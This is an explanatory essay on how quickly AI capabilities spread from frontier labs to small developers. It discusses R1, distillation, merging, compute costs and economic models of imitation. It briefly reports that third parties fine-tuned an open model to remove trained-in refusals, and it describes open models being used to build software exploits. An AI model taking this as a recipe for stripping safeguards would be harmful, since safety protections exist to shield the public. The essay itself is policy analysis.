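# Forecasting how fast AI capabilities spread among hundreds of small developers

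## What spreads, between whom, and why the timing matters

Capability diffusion is the spread of the ability to build, modify or run AI systems of a given performance from the first developer to others. Forecasters try to estimate how long this takes, mainly because governments, testers and security teams can use the time to prepare. Forecasts start from the frontier, the best performance that any developer has reached at a given date. Outsiders usually have to use the public frontier, which counts only released models. A follower is any developer working behind the frontier. Some followers are companies with thousands of specialised chips, but small developers are far more numerous. These are companies, academic groups or individuals that cannot pay for a frontier training run and mostly build on other people's models.

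One chain of events shows how a capability gets from the frontier to small developers. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI (2024) released o1-preview, a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. On the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong high-school mathematicians in the United States, o1-preview solved 44.6% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributed the gain to large-scale reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good outputs, and reported that accuracy kept rising with more of this training and with more time to think. OpenAI did not publish the details of its method, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users, giving competitive advantage as one reason. Competitors therefore knew little more than that such a model was possible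 and roughly how OpenAI had built it.

The Chinese company DeepSeek (2025) released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days later. R1 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters (the "weights"), run them and modify them. Its licence allows commercial use and allows people to train other models on its outputs. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, also published the method. They took a model that DeepSeek already had, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and sampled 16 answers to each question in fields such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the result. Each answer *i* got a reward *r*ᵢ, chiefly for being correct, and training then strengthened or weakened it according to its advantage over the rest of the group:

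*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A correct answer therefore counts most when nearly all the others are wrong. This procedure alone raised the AIME score of an experimental version, R1-Zero, from 15.6% to 77.9%. Further training stages made the model's output more readable, improved its performance on general tasks, and produced R1.

Within a week of R1's release, users of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, had posted more than 550 variants of it, according to a count by one user, fdaudens. Much of that work went into compressing the model to run on cheaper hardware, but some variants did change what it could do. Luo, Tan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, spent $4,500 bringing a very small relative of R1, which they named DeepScaleR, to about the level of o1-preview in contest mathematics.

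| Model | Developer | Released | AIME 2024, % | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | OpenAI | September 2024 | 44.6 | 73.3 |
| o1, December version | OpenAI | December 2024 | 79.2 | 75.7 |
| R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 79.8 | 71.5 |
| DeepScaleR | Berkeley group | 2025 | 43.1 | none reported |

### Two steps, not one

People often tell this story as a single movement, from OpenAI to everybody. It contains two, and they run on different inputs.

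A few well-funded laboratories usually do the work of bringing frontier capabilities to a good open-weight model. DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that it had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words). Guo and colleagues put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, for 147,000 hours of chip time at $2 an hour. A university department with a large donation could afford that, but the figure can mislead because it leaves out the cost of the base model, without which a group could not have started. Hugging Face's spring survey of open models (2026) found that the most popular ones came from large organisations, mostly American and Chinese.

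Even when the follower publishes its methods, it is hard to tell how much of this step is imitation and how much is independent discovery. DeepSeek worked out its own training procedure, but Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages in the base model's training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. They say they did not include these answers on purpose.

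The step from the open-weight model to hundreds of small developers takes far less money. It requires a usable licence, a model small enough for the developers' hardware and, above all, someone willing to publish the model. If DeepSeek had offered R1 only as a paid service, the ability to build such a model would still have passed from one rich laboratory to another, but Luo and colleagues would have had nothing to download. A forecast for small developers therefore has to predict whether someone will release a model as well as whether someone will manage to build it.

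The steps partly overlap. Eight days after R1's release, SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face wants to reverse-engineer DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model* (2025) reported that engineers at Hugging Face were trying to recreate R1 with every component public, since DeepSeek had withheld some of them. A variant can also be among the best open models. According to Hugging Face's *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"* (2026), the leading American open-weight model of November 2025, Deep Cogito's Cogito v2.1, was a modified version of DeepSeek-V3.

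### What a small developer can do without a large training run

Small developers make almost everything by modifying an existing model, called the base model here. They commonly do this in four ways.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, at a small fraction of the original cost. The search company Perplexity fine-tuned R1 to answer questions on subjects that the Chinese Communist Party censors. TestingCatalog's *Perplexity AI unlocks R1 1776 for developers with open source release* records that the resulting model, *R1 1776*, was available for download by 18 February 2025. In Perplexity's tests, it was as good at mathematics and reasoning as the original. The case shows that a third party can remove a trained-in reluctance in about a month and keep the model's abilities intact. Guo and colleagues warn that anyone who holds a public model can remove its safety protections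 in the same way.

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek assembled about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from an intermediate version of R1, and used them to train six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. Luo and colleagues at Berkeley started from the smallest, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They estimated that repeating DeepSeek's reinforcement learning directly would take at least 70,000 hours on an A100, a common data-centre chip, even for a model of this size. They needed only 3,800 because they started from the distilled model and let it write longer answers only as training progressed. Its AIME score rose from 28.8% to 43.1%. They describe this as beating o1-preview, for which they list 40.0%, but OpenAI's own figure is 44.6%, so "level with" is fairer. The comparison covers only competition mathematics,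 so the model should not be expected to match o1-preview's other abilities.

Merging combines the parameters of two or more models into a new one, with no further training at all. Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues (2025), in *Assembly of Experts*, did this at TNG, a German consulting firm, with R1 and a later version of DeepSeek-V3. In the simplest form each block of numbers in the child model is a weighted average of the corresponding blocks in the parents:

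*W*(child) = λ · *W*(V3) + (1 − λ) · *W*(R1), with λ between 0 and 1

Surprisingly, averaging billions of numbers in this way produced a working model in every mixture they tried. Reasoning improved smoothly as R1's share grew, but separate written chains of reasoning appeared abruptly at a share of about one half. The released version takes only some of its components from R1. It reasons about as well as R1 and writes some 40% less text, which makes it cheaper to run. Models can be merged this way only if they share an architecture, and in practice they usually descend from one base model, so a developer who merges can produce only models similar to those somebody else has released.

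A scaffold is software around a model, such as tools, memory, instructions or repeated attempts, that changes what the model can do without retraining it. Repetition alone raised R1-Zero's score on the AIME from 77.9% to 86.7%, when the most common of 16 answers was used. OpenAI ran a specialised version of o1 on the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, with software that chose which 50 of its many candidate programs to submit for each problem. It scored 213 points, compared with an average of 156 when the submissions were chosen at random. Scaffolds also work on closed models, which developers pay to use remotely. The owner of a closed model can monitor how customers use it and cut them off, whereas nobody can recall a model file that thousands of people have downloaded.

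### Spread of capability and spread of use

Adoption, the spread of use among people and firms, is different from the spread of capability. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, but hardly any of them could modify the model they use. Capability can also spread ahead of use, and R1 may be an example. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, in contrast to open models of mid-2026 such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3. "Nobody" is probably too strong. Hugging Face's retrospective describes companies putting R1 straight into production, and Klagges and colleagues report that their merged variant alone was handling close to 5 billion tokens a day on one hosting service by late May 2025. However, a token count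 does not prove that the output was valuable.

The disagreement matters less for safety than it might seem. One capable person who wants to misuse a dangerous capability can be enough to cause harm, whereas a product needs many satisfied users before it changes an economy. Adoption figures can badly understate how widely a capability has spread.

### Lag, catch-up time, first arrival and lead time

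R1 was released 130 days after o1-preview. That interval combines four different quantities, so it isn't a direct measure of the speed of diffusion.

A follower's lag is the time since the frontier was at the follower's current level. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates it as *D* − *T*, where *D* is the release date of the follower's model and *T* is the earliest date on which any proprietary model had scored at least as well. *How far behind are open models?* applies a similar rule to one score threshold at a time, using o1-preview and R1 as its example. The lag depends heavily on the threshold. At 40% on the AIME, R1 came 130 days after o1-preview. At 75%, which OpenAI's released models did not pass until December, R1 was only weeks behind. At 73% on GPQA Diamond, the lag could not yet be measured, because o1-preview had passed that score and R1 had not. OpenAI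 also had a stronger, unreleased o1 when it released o1-preview, so the lag behind public models understates the lag behind the best existing models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag of the best open models at about four months in May 2026.

Catch-up time is how long a follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped. If OpenAI had halted all work in January 2025, DeepSeek would still have had to gain the four points on GPQA Diamond that separated R1 from the December version of o1. We can't infer how long that would have taken from the 130-day lag, because lag depends on how fast the leader moved in the past, while catch-up time depends on how fast the follower can move from now on. In yaroslavvb's data for June 2026, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a composite index and had a lag of only 3.4 months at that level, but the best closed model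 had already reached 60.

First arrival is the date when the first follower, out of many, reaches a given capability. R1 is the best-known arrival, but it was not necessarily the first at every level. Guo and colleagues compare their distilled models with QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model that Alibaba's Qwen team had published in 2024. Among hundreds of developers, the fastest may be far ahead of the typical one, and a single open release makes the capability available to everyone.

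Lead time is the period between the first sign of a capability and its wide availability, during which evaluators, regulators and defenders can act. Some policy writers call a closely related period an adaptation buffer. The public had almost no lead time after OpenAI announced o1-preview, a reasoning model, because paying ChatGPT subscribers could use it under OpenAI's supervision the same day. The public had at most 130 days' notice before people could use and modify a reasoning model without supervision. The US and UK AI Safety Institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, had somewhat longer because OpenAI gave them early access to a research version.

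Evaluators need that time to build tests and look for dangerous abilities while the developer can still add safeguards or hold a model back. Regulators need it to gather evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": acting too early can entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Defenders need it to prepare for attacks. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. It did this after the fixes were public but before users had received them. A software company that knows such a model is six months away can shorten its update cycle in advance.

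Whether defenders get six months or six weeks depends on what drives the spread, and there are three rival views. The first is that more developers means faster diffusion, because many independent searchers, trying different things in parallel and building on one another's results, find improvements faster than a few large laboratories can. The second is that the leaders' computing power sets the pace, because large experiments produce the advances that followers later copy, and followers without comparable resources stay behind. The third is that diminishing returns to scale bring followers close to the leader however many followers there are, because each further multiplication of the leader's spending yields a smaller gain in performance.

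## First view: many independent searchers make progress faster

The argument that many independent searchers speed up progress is much older than language models. Its most developed version comes from evolutionary economics, which treats an industry roughly as a biologist treats a population, in which firms differ, the better ones grow, and new differences keep appearing. Winter and Nelson (1982), in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, built the computer model that most later work in the school derives from.

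Firms in this model differ in their routines, settled ways of doing things that range from a production method to a rule for setting the research budget. Winter (1983) explains in *Schumpeterian Competition in Alternative Technological Regimes* that an industry's routines can improve in two ways. Through selection, firms with good routines earn more and expand, so their routines account for more of the industry even if no firm changes its own. Through search, a firm replaces a routine with a new one or with one a competitor already uses. Both kinds of search have limits. Windrum (2004) notes in *Neo-Schumpeterian Simulation Models* that a firm in the original model is most likely to discover techniques close to the one it already uses, and most likely to copy techniques that already produce a large share of the industry's output.

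Search works like a lottery. In Winter's version, a firm's chance of getting an innovation draw in a given period is

*P*(innovation draw) = *a* · *r* · *K*

where *K* is the firm's capital, *r* is its spending on innovative research per unit of capital, and *a* is how readily such research yields results. A separate draw for imitation follows the same rule with its own budget. An innovation draw gives the firm a random new productivity level, and an imitation draw reveals a technique that another firm uses. The firm then keeps the best of what it has:

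*A*(next period) = max(*A*(now), *A*(imitated), *A*(invented))

This formula takes the maximum, so the more firms are searching, the more likely it is that one of them finds something better. A bad draw loses only the money spent on it, while a good one stays in use and others can copy it later.

The formula also suggests that an industry that starts with many searchers may not keep them, which is a problem for the first view. The chance of a draw rises with *K*, so large firms get more draws than small ones, win more often and grow larger still. Winter and Nelson found that industries tend to become concentrated for this reason.

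### When outsiders innovate

The economist Joseph Schumpeter held both positions at different times. In 1911 he credited innovation mainly to newcomers who set up beside the old firms, and decades later he credited it to the research laboratories of large companies. Winter treated these as descriptions of two kinds of industry and simulated forty years of each. Both industries had the same founder, and in both a would-be entrant with a new idea appeared about once every five years on average.

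In the "entrepreneurial" industry, a new idea is a complete technique, and whoever has it can start producing. In the "routinised" industry, an idea improves only part of what a firm does, so the firm has to combine it with existing know-how. The typical result is the geometric mean of the two:

productivity = √(productivity of the new idea × productivity of existing know-how)

An established firm combines the idea with its own technique, while a newcomer can combine it only with public knowledge, which never improves in the simulation.

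| | Entrepreneurial | Routinised |
|---|---|---|
| Innovations by entrants : by established firms | 2 : 1 | 1 : almost 23 |
| Research on innovation at the end, % of sales | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| Firms at the end | 14 | 8 |
| Largest firm's market share at the end | 16% | 39% |
| Average productivity at the end | 0.45 | 0.61 |

The industry of established firms ended up more productive, which counts against the view that outsiders do better. But Winter ran each case only once, chose the settings to bring out the contrast, and presents the cases as numerical examples, so the productivity gap is weak evidence about real industries.

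The role of public knowledge is more relevant to AI. After twenty years in the routinised industry, a typical new idea is worth about 0.30. A newcomer that combines it with public knowledge, fixed at 0.133, gets √(0.30 × 0.133) = 0.20, while an established firm that has already reached 0.27 gets 0.28 from the same idea. The newcomer cannot compete, however good the idea is, because everything else in its product is twenty years out of date. If somebody publishes the 0.27 technique, the newcomer gets 0.28 too. An open-weight release does roughly this for small developers, which explains why a group with one good idea and $4,500 could do something useful in 2025.

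### A hundred rounds of trial and copying

Kerber and Saam (2001), in *Competition as a Test of Hypotheses*, set out to isolate the effect of numbers. Their model has no prices, costs or research budgets. Each firm carries out several activities, such as design, production and marketing, and each activity has a "fitness" score that starts at 1.0. A firm's overall fitness is the average of these scores. The same three steps then repeat for 100 periods:

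1. Every firm changes all its activities at random. Each new score comes from a normal distribution centred on the old score, with a standard deviation of 0.05, so a change is as likely to do harm as good.
2. The market ranks the firms by overall fitness. Everyone learns which firm is best, but nobody learns which of its activities made it so.
3. Every other firm closes half the gap between itself and the leader on every activity, including any on which it was ahead.

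Kerber and Saam varied the number of firms from two to ten. They also ran a version in which firms could not copy one of the activities, as might happen with a patented process or an unusual company culture. With seven activities, average fitness after 100 periods, over 20 runs, was:

| Number of firms | Firms can copy everything | Firms cannot copy one activity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.63 | 1.21 |
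| 4 | 2.06 | 1.35 |
| 6 | 2.35 | 1.56 |
| 8 | 2.53 | 1.59 |
| 10 | 2.67 | 1.61 |

Industries with more firms learned faster, but only because firms copied each other. Without copying, each firm would drift at random and the industry would on average make no progress, however many firms it had. Learning was also slower when each firm had more activities. Ten firms with two activities each reached 4.14, while ten firms with ten activities each reached only 2.39, because it is hard to tell from a large bundle's market performance how good any one activity is, and firms copy the leader's weaknesses along with its strengths.

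The right-hand column is more surprising, because preventing firms from copying just one of the seven activities wiped out nearly two-thirds of the gain. Kerber and Saam calculate that the lost opportunities to learn would by themselves have lowered the result for six firms only from 2.35 to about 2.13, yet it fell to 1.56. Part of the remaining drop comes from what they call lock-in. A firm may lead because of the one activity nobody can copy. Its rivals then copy everything else it does, even where their own methods are better, and the leader has nobody to learn from. Fitness reached only 1.28 in the run with the longest lock-ins, but runs with little or no lock-in still averaged only 1.65, so lock-in cannot explain the whole drop.

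In AI, the activity that others cannot copy might be an unpublished training method, private data or access to many chips. If the simulation's result holds for AI, extra developers add little when one activity cannot be copied. In the simulation, going from six firms to ten raised fitness by 0.05 in that case, compared with 0.32 when firms could copy everything.

The model assumes that firms cannot tell whether a change is an improvement until the market has judged it, which favours the first view. AI developers test changes before release and discard those that fail, so a developer working alone can make steady progress. A large laboratory that runs a thousand experiments is in effect many searchers. Progress therefore depends on the number of independent attempts, and the number of companies is only a rough proxy for that. Kerber and Saam warn that economies of scale in research could outweigh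 the effect they found.

### What extra searchers are worth

How much should a forecaster expect from hundreds of developers rather than ten? Suppose each makes one independent attempt, and the results follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *s*. The expected best of *N* attempts is then

*μ* + *e*(*N*) · *s*

where *e*(*N*) depends only on the number of attempts. The table compares it with the same quantity for a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme results are much more common.

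| Attempts | Normal: expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Heavy-tailed: the same |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.53 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 13.91 |

If results are normally distributed, the first ten attempts gain 1.54 standard deviations, the next 90 add 0.97, and the 900 after that add 0.73. Very good results get rarer at an accelerating rate, so each further improvement takes many more attempts than the one before. For large *N*, *e*(*N*) grows only about as fast as √(2 ln *N*).

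The heavy-tailed column uses a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a result exceeds *x* is *x*^(−3) for any *x* above 1. The expected best result then grows roughly as the cube root of *N*, so each tenfold increase in attempts roughly doubles it, and adding a developer is still well worthwhile when there are already about a thousand.

Which column better describes AI probably depends on what people are searching for. Test scores stop at 100%, so a thousand variants of one model cannot produce a score fourteen standard deviations above the average. When people search for new methods instead, most of what they find changes nothing, but occasionally a new method changes what everybody else can afford to do, and a large crowd is more likely to include the person who finds it.

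Both columns describe a single round, but the strongest argument for the first view depends on repeated rounds. Suppose there are 1,000 attempts with normally distributed results. If they are all made at once, the best is expected to be 3.24 standard deviations above the average. If they are made in 100 rounds of ten, and everybody adopts the best result before the next round, the expected total gain is 100 × 1.54 = 154 standard deviations. This assumes that improvements add up and that good ideas don't run out, which isn't safe to assume over a hundred rounds. But the difference is so large that much of it would probably remain under more cautious assumptions.

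The same arithmetic reproduces Kerber and Saam's simulations. Under their rules the average gain in each period is approximately

*λ* · *e*(*N*) · *s* / √(1 − (1 − *λ*)²)

Here *λ* is the share of the gap that followers close (0.5), and *s* is the standard deviation that one period's changes add to a firm's overall fitness. With seven activities, *s* is 0.05/√7, or 0.019. The square root in the formula accounts for differences between firms that remain from earlier periods. Over 100 periods, the formula gives a gain of 0.62 for two firms and 1.68 for ten. The simulations gave 0.63 and 1.67.

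Kerber and Saam did not go beyond ten firms, but for 1,000 firms the formula gives a gain of 3.54, so a hundredfold increase in the number of firms only about doubles the speed. Going from 100 firms to 200 adds less than 10%. Halving the length of a round doubles the speed with any number of firms. Forecasters should therefore give more weight to how quickly small developers publish and copy than to how many there are, especially because developers who start from the same model and read the same papers make overlapping attempts.

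A possible drawback of fast copying is that everyone may copy the same firm. Denrell and Fang's *Competition, Shifting Leadership, and Industry Progress* simulates 100 firms that each make 100 choices, with ten options per choice and only one of them right. The firms start at random, with about 10 right answers on average and about 18 for the best, and improve only by copying the current leader. When one firm started with 30 right answers, the industry performed worse in the end than when that firm started with 20. The other firms had replaced some of their own right answers with the leader's mistakes, and some right answers disappeared from the industry altogether. Adding a second strong firm, with 28 right answers, prevented most of this harm because followers could learn from more than one firm. The problem also disappeared when followers copied quickly enough to catch up before the leader's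 choices had replaced all the others. The simulated firms never experiment on their own, so the results exaggerate the danger for AI developers, but they are a reason to prefer several competing open models to one that everybody uses.

### The "no moat" memo

Luke Sernau, a Google engineer, applied this way of thinking to AI in a memo that circulated inside the company in early April 2023 (Fortune, 2023). Sernau argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", an advantage that protects a business from competitors, against the many people working on open models. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked text a month later in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, adding that they disagreed with it.

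His evidence was a few weeks of work on LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta. The weights leaked on 3 March 2023. By 12 March someone was running one of the models, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer. A day later, people could fine-tune one within hours on a single consumer graphics card. On 3 April a group at Berkeley released Koala, a chatbot that cost about $100 to train. In the group's tests, people preferred Koala to ChatGPT or had no preference more than half the time, although they chose ChatGPT slightly more often than Koala.

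Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, made much of this affordable. Fine-tuning normally adjusts every number in a model's large weight matrices. LoRA leaves a matrix *W* alone and learns a correction made of two thin matrices:

*W*(new) = *W* + *B* · *A*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, together they contain about 65,000. Developers can easily share corrections this small and add one on top of another. Sernau expected the improvements to accumulate until small models overtook large ones. He said researchers around the world were exploring in a "breadth-first way" that Google could not match. In the economists' terms, LoRA reduced the cost of each attempt and the length of each round.

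He predicted that open alternatives would eventually eclipse OpenAI unless it changed its attitude to them. Zemlin (2025), in *We Have No Moat*, thought events were proving him right. Zemlin runs the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software, so he is hardly neutral, but his examples are real. Hugging Face published an open version of OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, a day after the original. Researchers at Stanford turned an open model into a reasoning model with 1,000 examples and 26 minutes of training, for $30.

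Both examples support a narrower claim than Sernau's. Zemlin himself said the copy of Deep Research was not yet as good as the original, and the Stanford group's base model had cost far more than $30. Small developers quickly adapted and reproduced what others had built, but they did not overtake the leaders. In May 2026, more than three years after the memo, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were still about four months behind on average. The evidence gives less support to Sernau's preference for small models. He recommended models of under 20 billion parameters, but DeepSeek built R1, the open model that came closest to o1 in early 2025, on one with 671 billion.

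He was right that a capability, once public, would be cheap to modify and impossible to contain. For anyone worried about misuse, this matters more than the memo's argument about who would win.

### Who pays for the research?

Schumpeter's later work suggests an objection. Small imitators cannot pay for expensive research, and if they copy fast enough, they may discourage everyone else from paying for it, since innovators need some time without competition to recover their costs. Innovators in Winter's simulation had that time because a new technique stayed secret for two years on average before anyone could imitate it. OpenAI had 130 days between releasing o1-preview and facing an open-weight competitor.

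Supporters of the first view can answer that small developers don't have to pay, because someone richer already has. Sernau's memo gives a reason why a rich company would let them benefit. Many outsiders were improving models built on Meta's architecture, and Meta could use their work in its own products for free. Without new releases, though, small developers would be like Winter's newcomer, combining new ideas with ageing public knowledge.

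Money may also buy better attempts. In the formula for repeated search, progress is proportional to *s*, the typical size of the change that one attempt produces, but it depends on the number of developers only through *e*(*N*), which grows slowly. Ten developers whose experiments have twice the usual *s* would advance as fast as more than 500 developers with the usual *s*. If *s* depends on how much computing power a developer can put into an experiment, a few large laboratories could advance faster than a very large number of small developers.

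## Second view: the leaders' computing power sets the pace

If money buys better attempts, a forecaster should focus more on how much the richest developer can spend on computing power, or compute, than on the number of followers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) starts from the falling cost of training. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell because chips did more computation per dollar and researchers found algorithms that need fewer calculations.

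In a longer version of the paper, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) combine the two causes in one formula:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Here *i* is the money a developer spends on training compute, *f*ₕ converts dollars into calculations, and *f*ₐ converts calculations into performance, *p*. Both conversions improve over time, so a given level of performance costs less each year and more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance each year, which they call the performance effect. Because the same improvements cause both effects, whatever helps a small developer reach last year's frontier also helps the largest spender push the frontier further.

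### A worked example

Pilz and colleagues report that the number of calculations AI chips perform per dollar doubles about every two years, which is growth of 1.4 times a year. Epoch AI's best guess, in a review of AI software progress, is that better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year. Together, these rates cut the cost of a given capability about 14-fold a year.

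Suppose that a capability costs $1.4 billion to train today, and that three developers have fixed budgets of $100 million, $10 million and $100,000. After a year the capability costs $100 million, and the largest spender trains it. The second developer can afford it about ten months after the leader, and the third 2.6 years after the leader. By then the leader's $100 million buys performance that would have cost $100 billion when the leader first trained the capability.

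The delay follows from two numbers, the ratio *R* between the leader's budget and the follower's, and the factor *g* by which costs fall each year:

delay in years = ln *R* / ln *g*

Epoch AI's estimate is very uncertain, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold a year, so the table also shows the delay at both ends.

| Software gain per year | Total fall in cost per year | Delay with a tenth of the leader's budget | Delay with a thousandth |
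|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.8-fold | 27 months | 6.6 years |
| 10-fold | 14-fold | 10 months | 2.6 years |
| 50-fold | 71-fold | 6.5 months | 1.6 years |

Because the delay grows with the logarithm of the gap, even a large change in the gap has a modest effect. In the middle row, widening the gap from tenfold to twentyfold adds about three months to the delay.

The example assumes that budgets stay fixed, everyone has the same algorithms, and nobody can use a model that somebody else trained. Pilz and colleagues relax each assumption. The gap widens because the largest spenders have been doubling their investment in training about every two years and publish less than they used to. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but gave almost no such details for GPT-4 in 2023.

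An open-weight release has a much larger effect in the opposite direction. A developer who would need another 2.6 years to train a model can download it in an afternoon. So for hundreds of small developers, the last column matters much less than how soon a better-funded follower reaches the capability and releases the weights.

### Why the largest spender usually gets there first

Pilz and colleagues expect developers that invest heavily in computing power to discover most new capabilities, including dangerous ones. Some capabilities appear only above a certain level of performance. Falling costs raise every developer's performance at once, so the developer that already had the highest performance crosses the next threshold first and may be the only one with the new capability for a while. Their example is GPT-4, probably the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, which had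 new abilities in mathematics and coding.

Some specialised models are exceptions because they need far less compute. DeepMind's first AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the compute of GPT-3, a language model of the same year. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar specialised tools could help someone develop a biological weapon. An evaluator who watches only the largest training runs could miss such tools.

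A leading developer can also release a model without knowing everything it can do, and outsiders may later be the first to discover a dangerous use. In that case, the developer's head start gives defenders no time to prepare.

### Can followers invent their way past a tenfold gap?

In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho examines how followers might make up for having a tenth of the leaders' compute. That gap is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined.

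A follower can invent better methods, copy the leader's methods, or train on the outputs of the leader's models. Ho asks whether each of these helps followers more than leaders. If a new method makes everyone twice as efficient, a tenfold gap between leader and follower stays the same.

A shortage of compute does encourage invention. DeepSeek came up with the training method behind R1, and a developer with small training runs loses less when a risky idea fails. But testing ideas takes compute, and AI companies spend most of theirs on experiments. Ho adds that the leading American laboratories can outbid their rivals for researchers. A junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

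Some inventions also help developers more if they train the biggest models. Epoch AI describes experiments that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10¹⁵ calculations of training, and 26 times as efficient with thirty times as much training. These models were tiny by current standards, so applying the trend to frontier training runs requires a bold extrapolation.

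Ho also points out that OpenAI and Google, which both had a lot of compute, developed modern language models, the scaling laws that relate compute to performance, and reasoning models. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because those companies also had many of the best researchers, and Ho accepts that the inventions may not have needed much compute. Still, it gives no reason to expect developers with less compute to invent faster.

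### Copying what a leader has shown to be possible

Copying has a better record. Ho compares it to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory has done something, others know it can be done and put more effort into it.

In late 2020 DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, a far more accurate successor to AlphaFold. Outsiders knew the outline of its design but not the exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it. Within seven months a small academic team had built its own version, RoseTTAFold. It averaged about 80% on a standard measure of how closely predicted protein shapes match real ones, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Ho roughly estimates that RoseTTAFold took about half as much training compute. The team published on the same day DeepMind published its full method, so it can't have relied on DeepMind's paper.

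Reasoning models spread faster. Several laboratories followed OpenAI's o1 within months, and Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, although the figure for o1 is little better than a guess. Ho has also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the technique about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. If that's true, another rich laboratory copied it first, which counts against the view that copying mainly helps developers with less money.

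Ideas flow in both directions between richer and poorer organisations. Large laboratories read academic papers and study open models, and researchers move both ways. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models.

Ho also points out that copying takes time. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might still need a three-month training run to use it, while the leader moved on. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could just copy other developers' results.

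The three-month delay applies less when a developer already has a suitable base model, as DeepSeek did for R1. Shayne Longpre, an AI policy researcher, says in Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* that much progress now comes from further training or from giving a model more time to reason, and that companies release the resulting variants every week or two. The same article reports that Zhipu AI released GLM-5 within a week of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. A week is too short for copying, so the two companies must have been working towards similar models at the same time. Users then quickly compressed GLM-5 to run on their own machines.

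Ho concludes that copying doesn't make up for a tenfold gap in computing power, and that is probably right for the race to lead. For someone preparing a defence, though, it matters more that followers came close to matching two major breakthroughs in four to seven months without seeing the original methods.

### Training on a stronger model's outputs

Distillation is the route that most clearly favours followers. Leaders also use it to make cheaper versions of their own models, but nobody can sell them a model much better than the ones they have.

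DeepSeek's smaller models show how much of a teacher model's ability its students retain. Ho compares R1, the teacher, with four students built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. R1 uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, and the table gives the number of parameters used.

| Model | Parameters in use, billions | AIME, % | MATH, % | GPQA, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
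| Student, 32B | 32 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student, 14B | 14 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Student, 7B | 7 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

Even the smallest student keeps most of the teacher's score on MATH, a set of easier competition problems, but it keeps little more than a third on the harder AIME. Judging distillation by MATH alone would therefore greatly overestimate it. Ho finds that distillation reduces the training compute needed for a good GPQA score by a factor of several, and for a good MATH score by a factor of hundreds or more.

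The amount of data also matters. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples came to about 4 billion tokens. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compares these students with Qwen models trained on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples, the dataset behind the Stanford group's $30 reasoning model. At 32 billion parameters, the model trained on 1,000 examples scored 87% on MATH, against 91% for DeepSeek's student, but only 37% on the AIME, against 83%. At 1.5 billion parameters, it fell far behind on both. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so its scores are noisy, but differences this large are unlikely to be chance. A very cheap copy can match its teacher on moderately hard problems and still fail on the hardest ones, which may be the ones that matter for safety.

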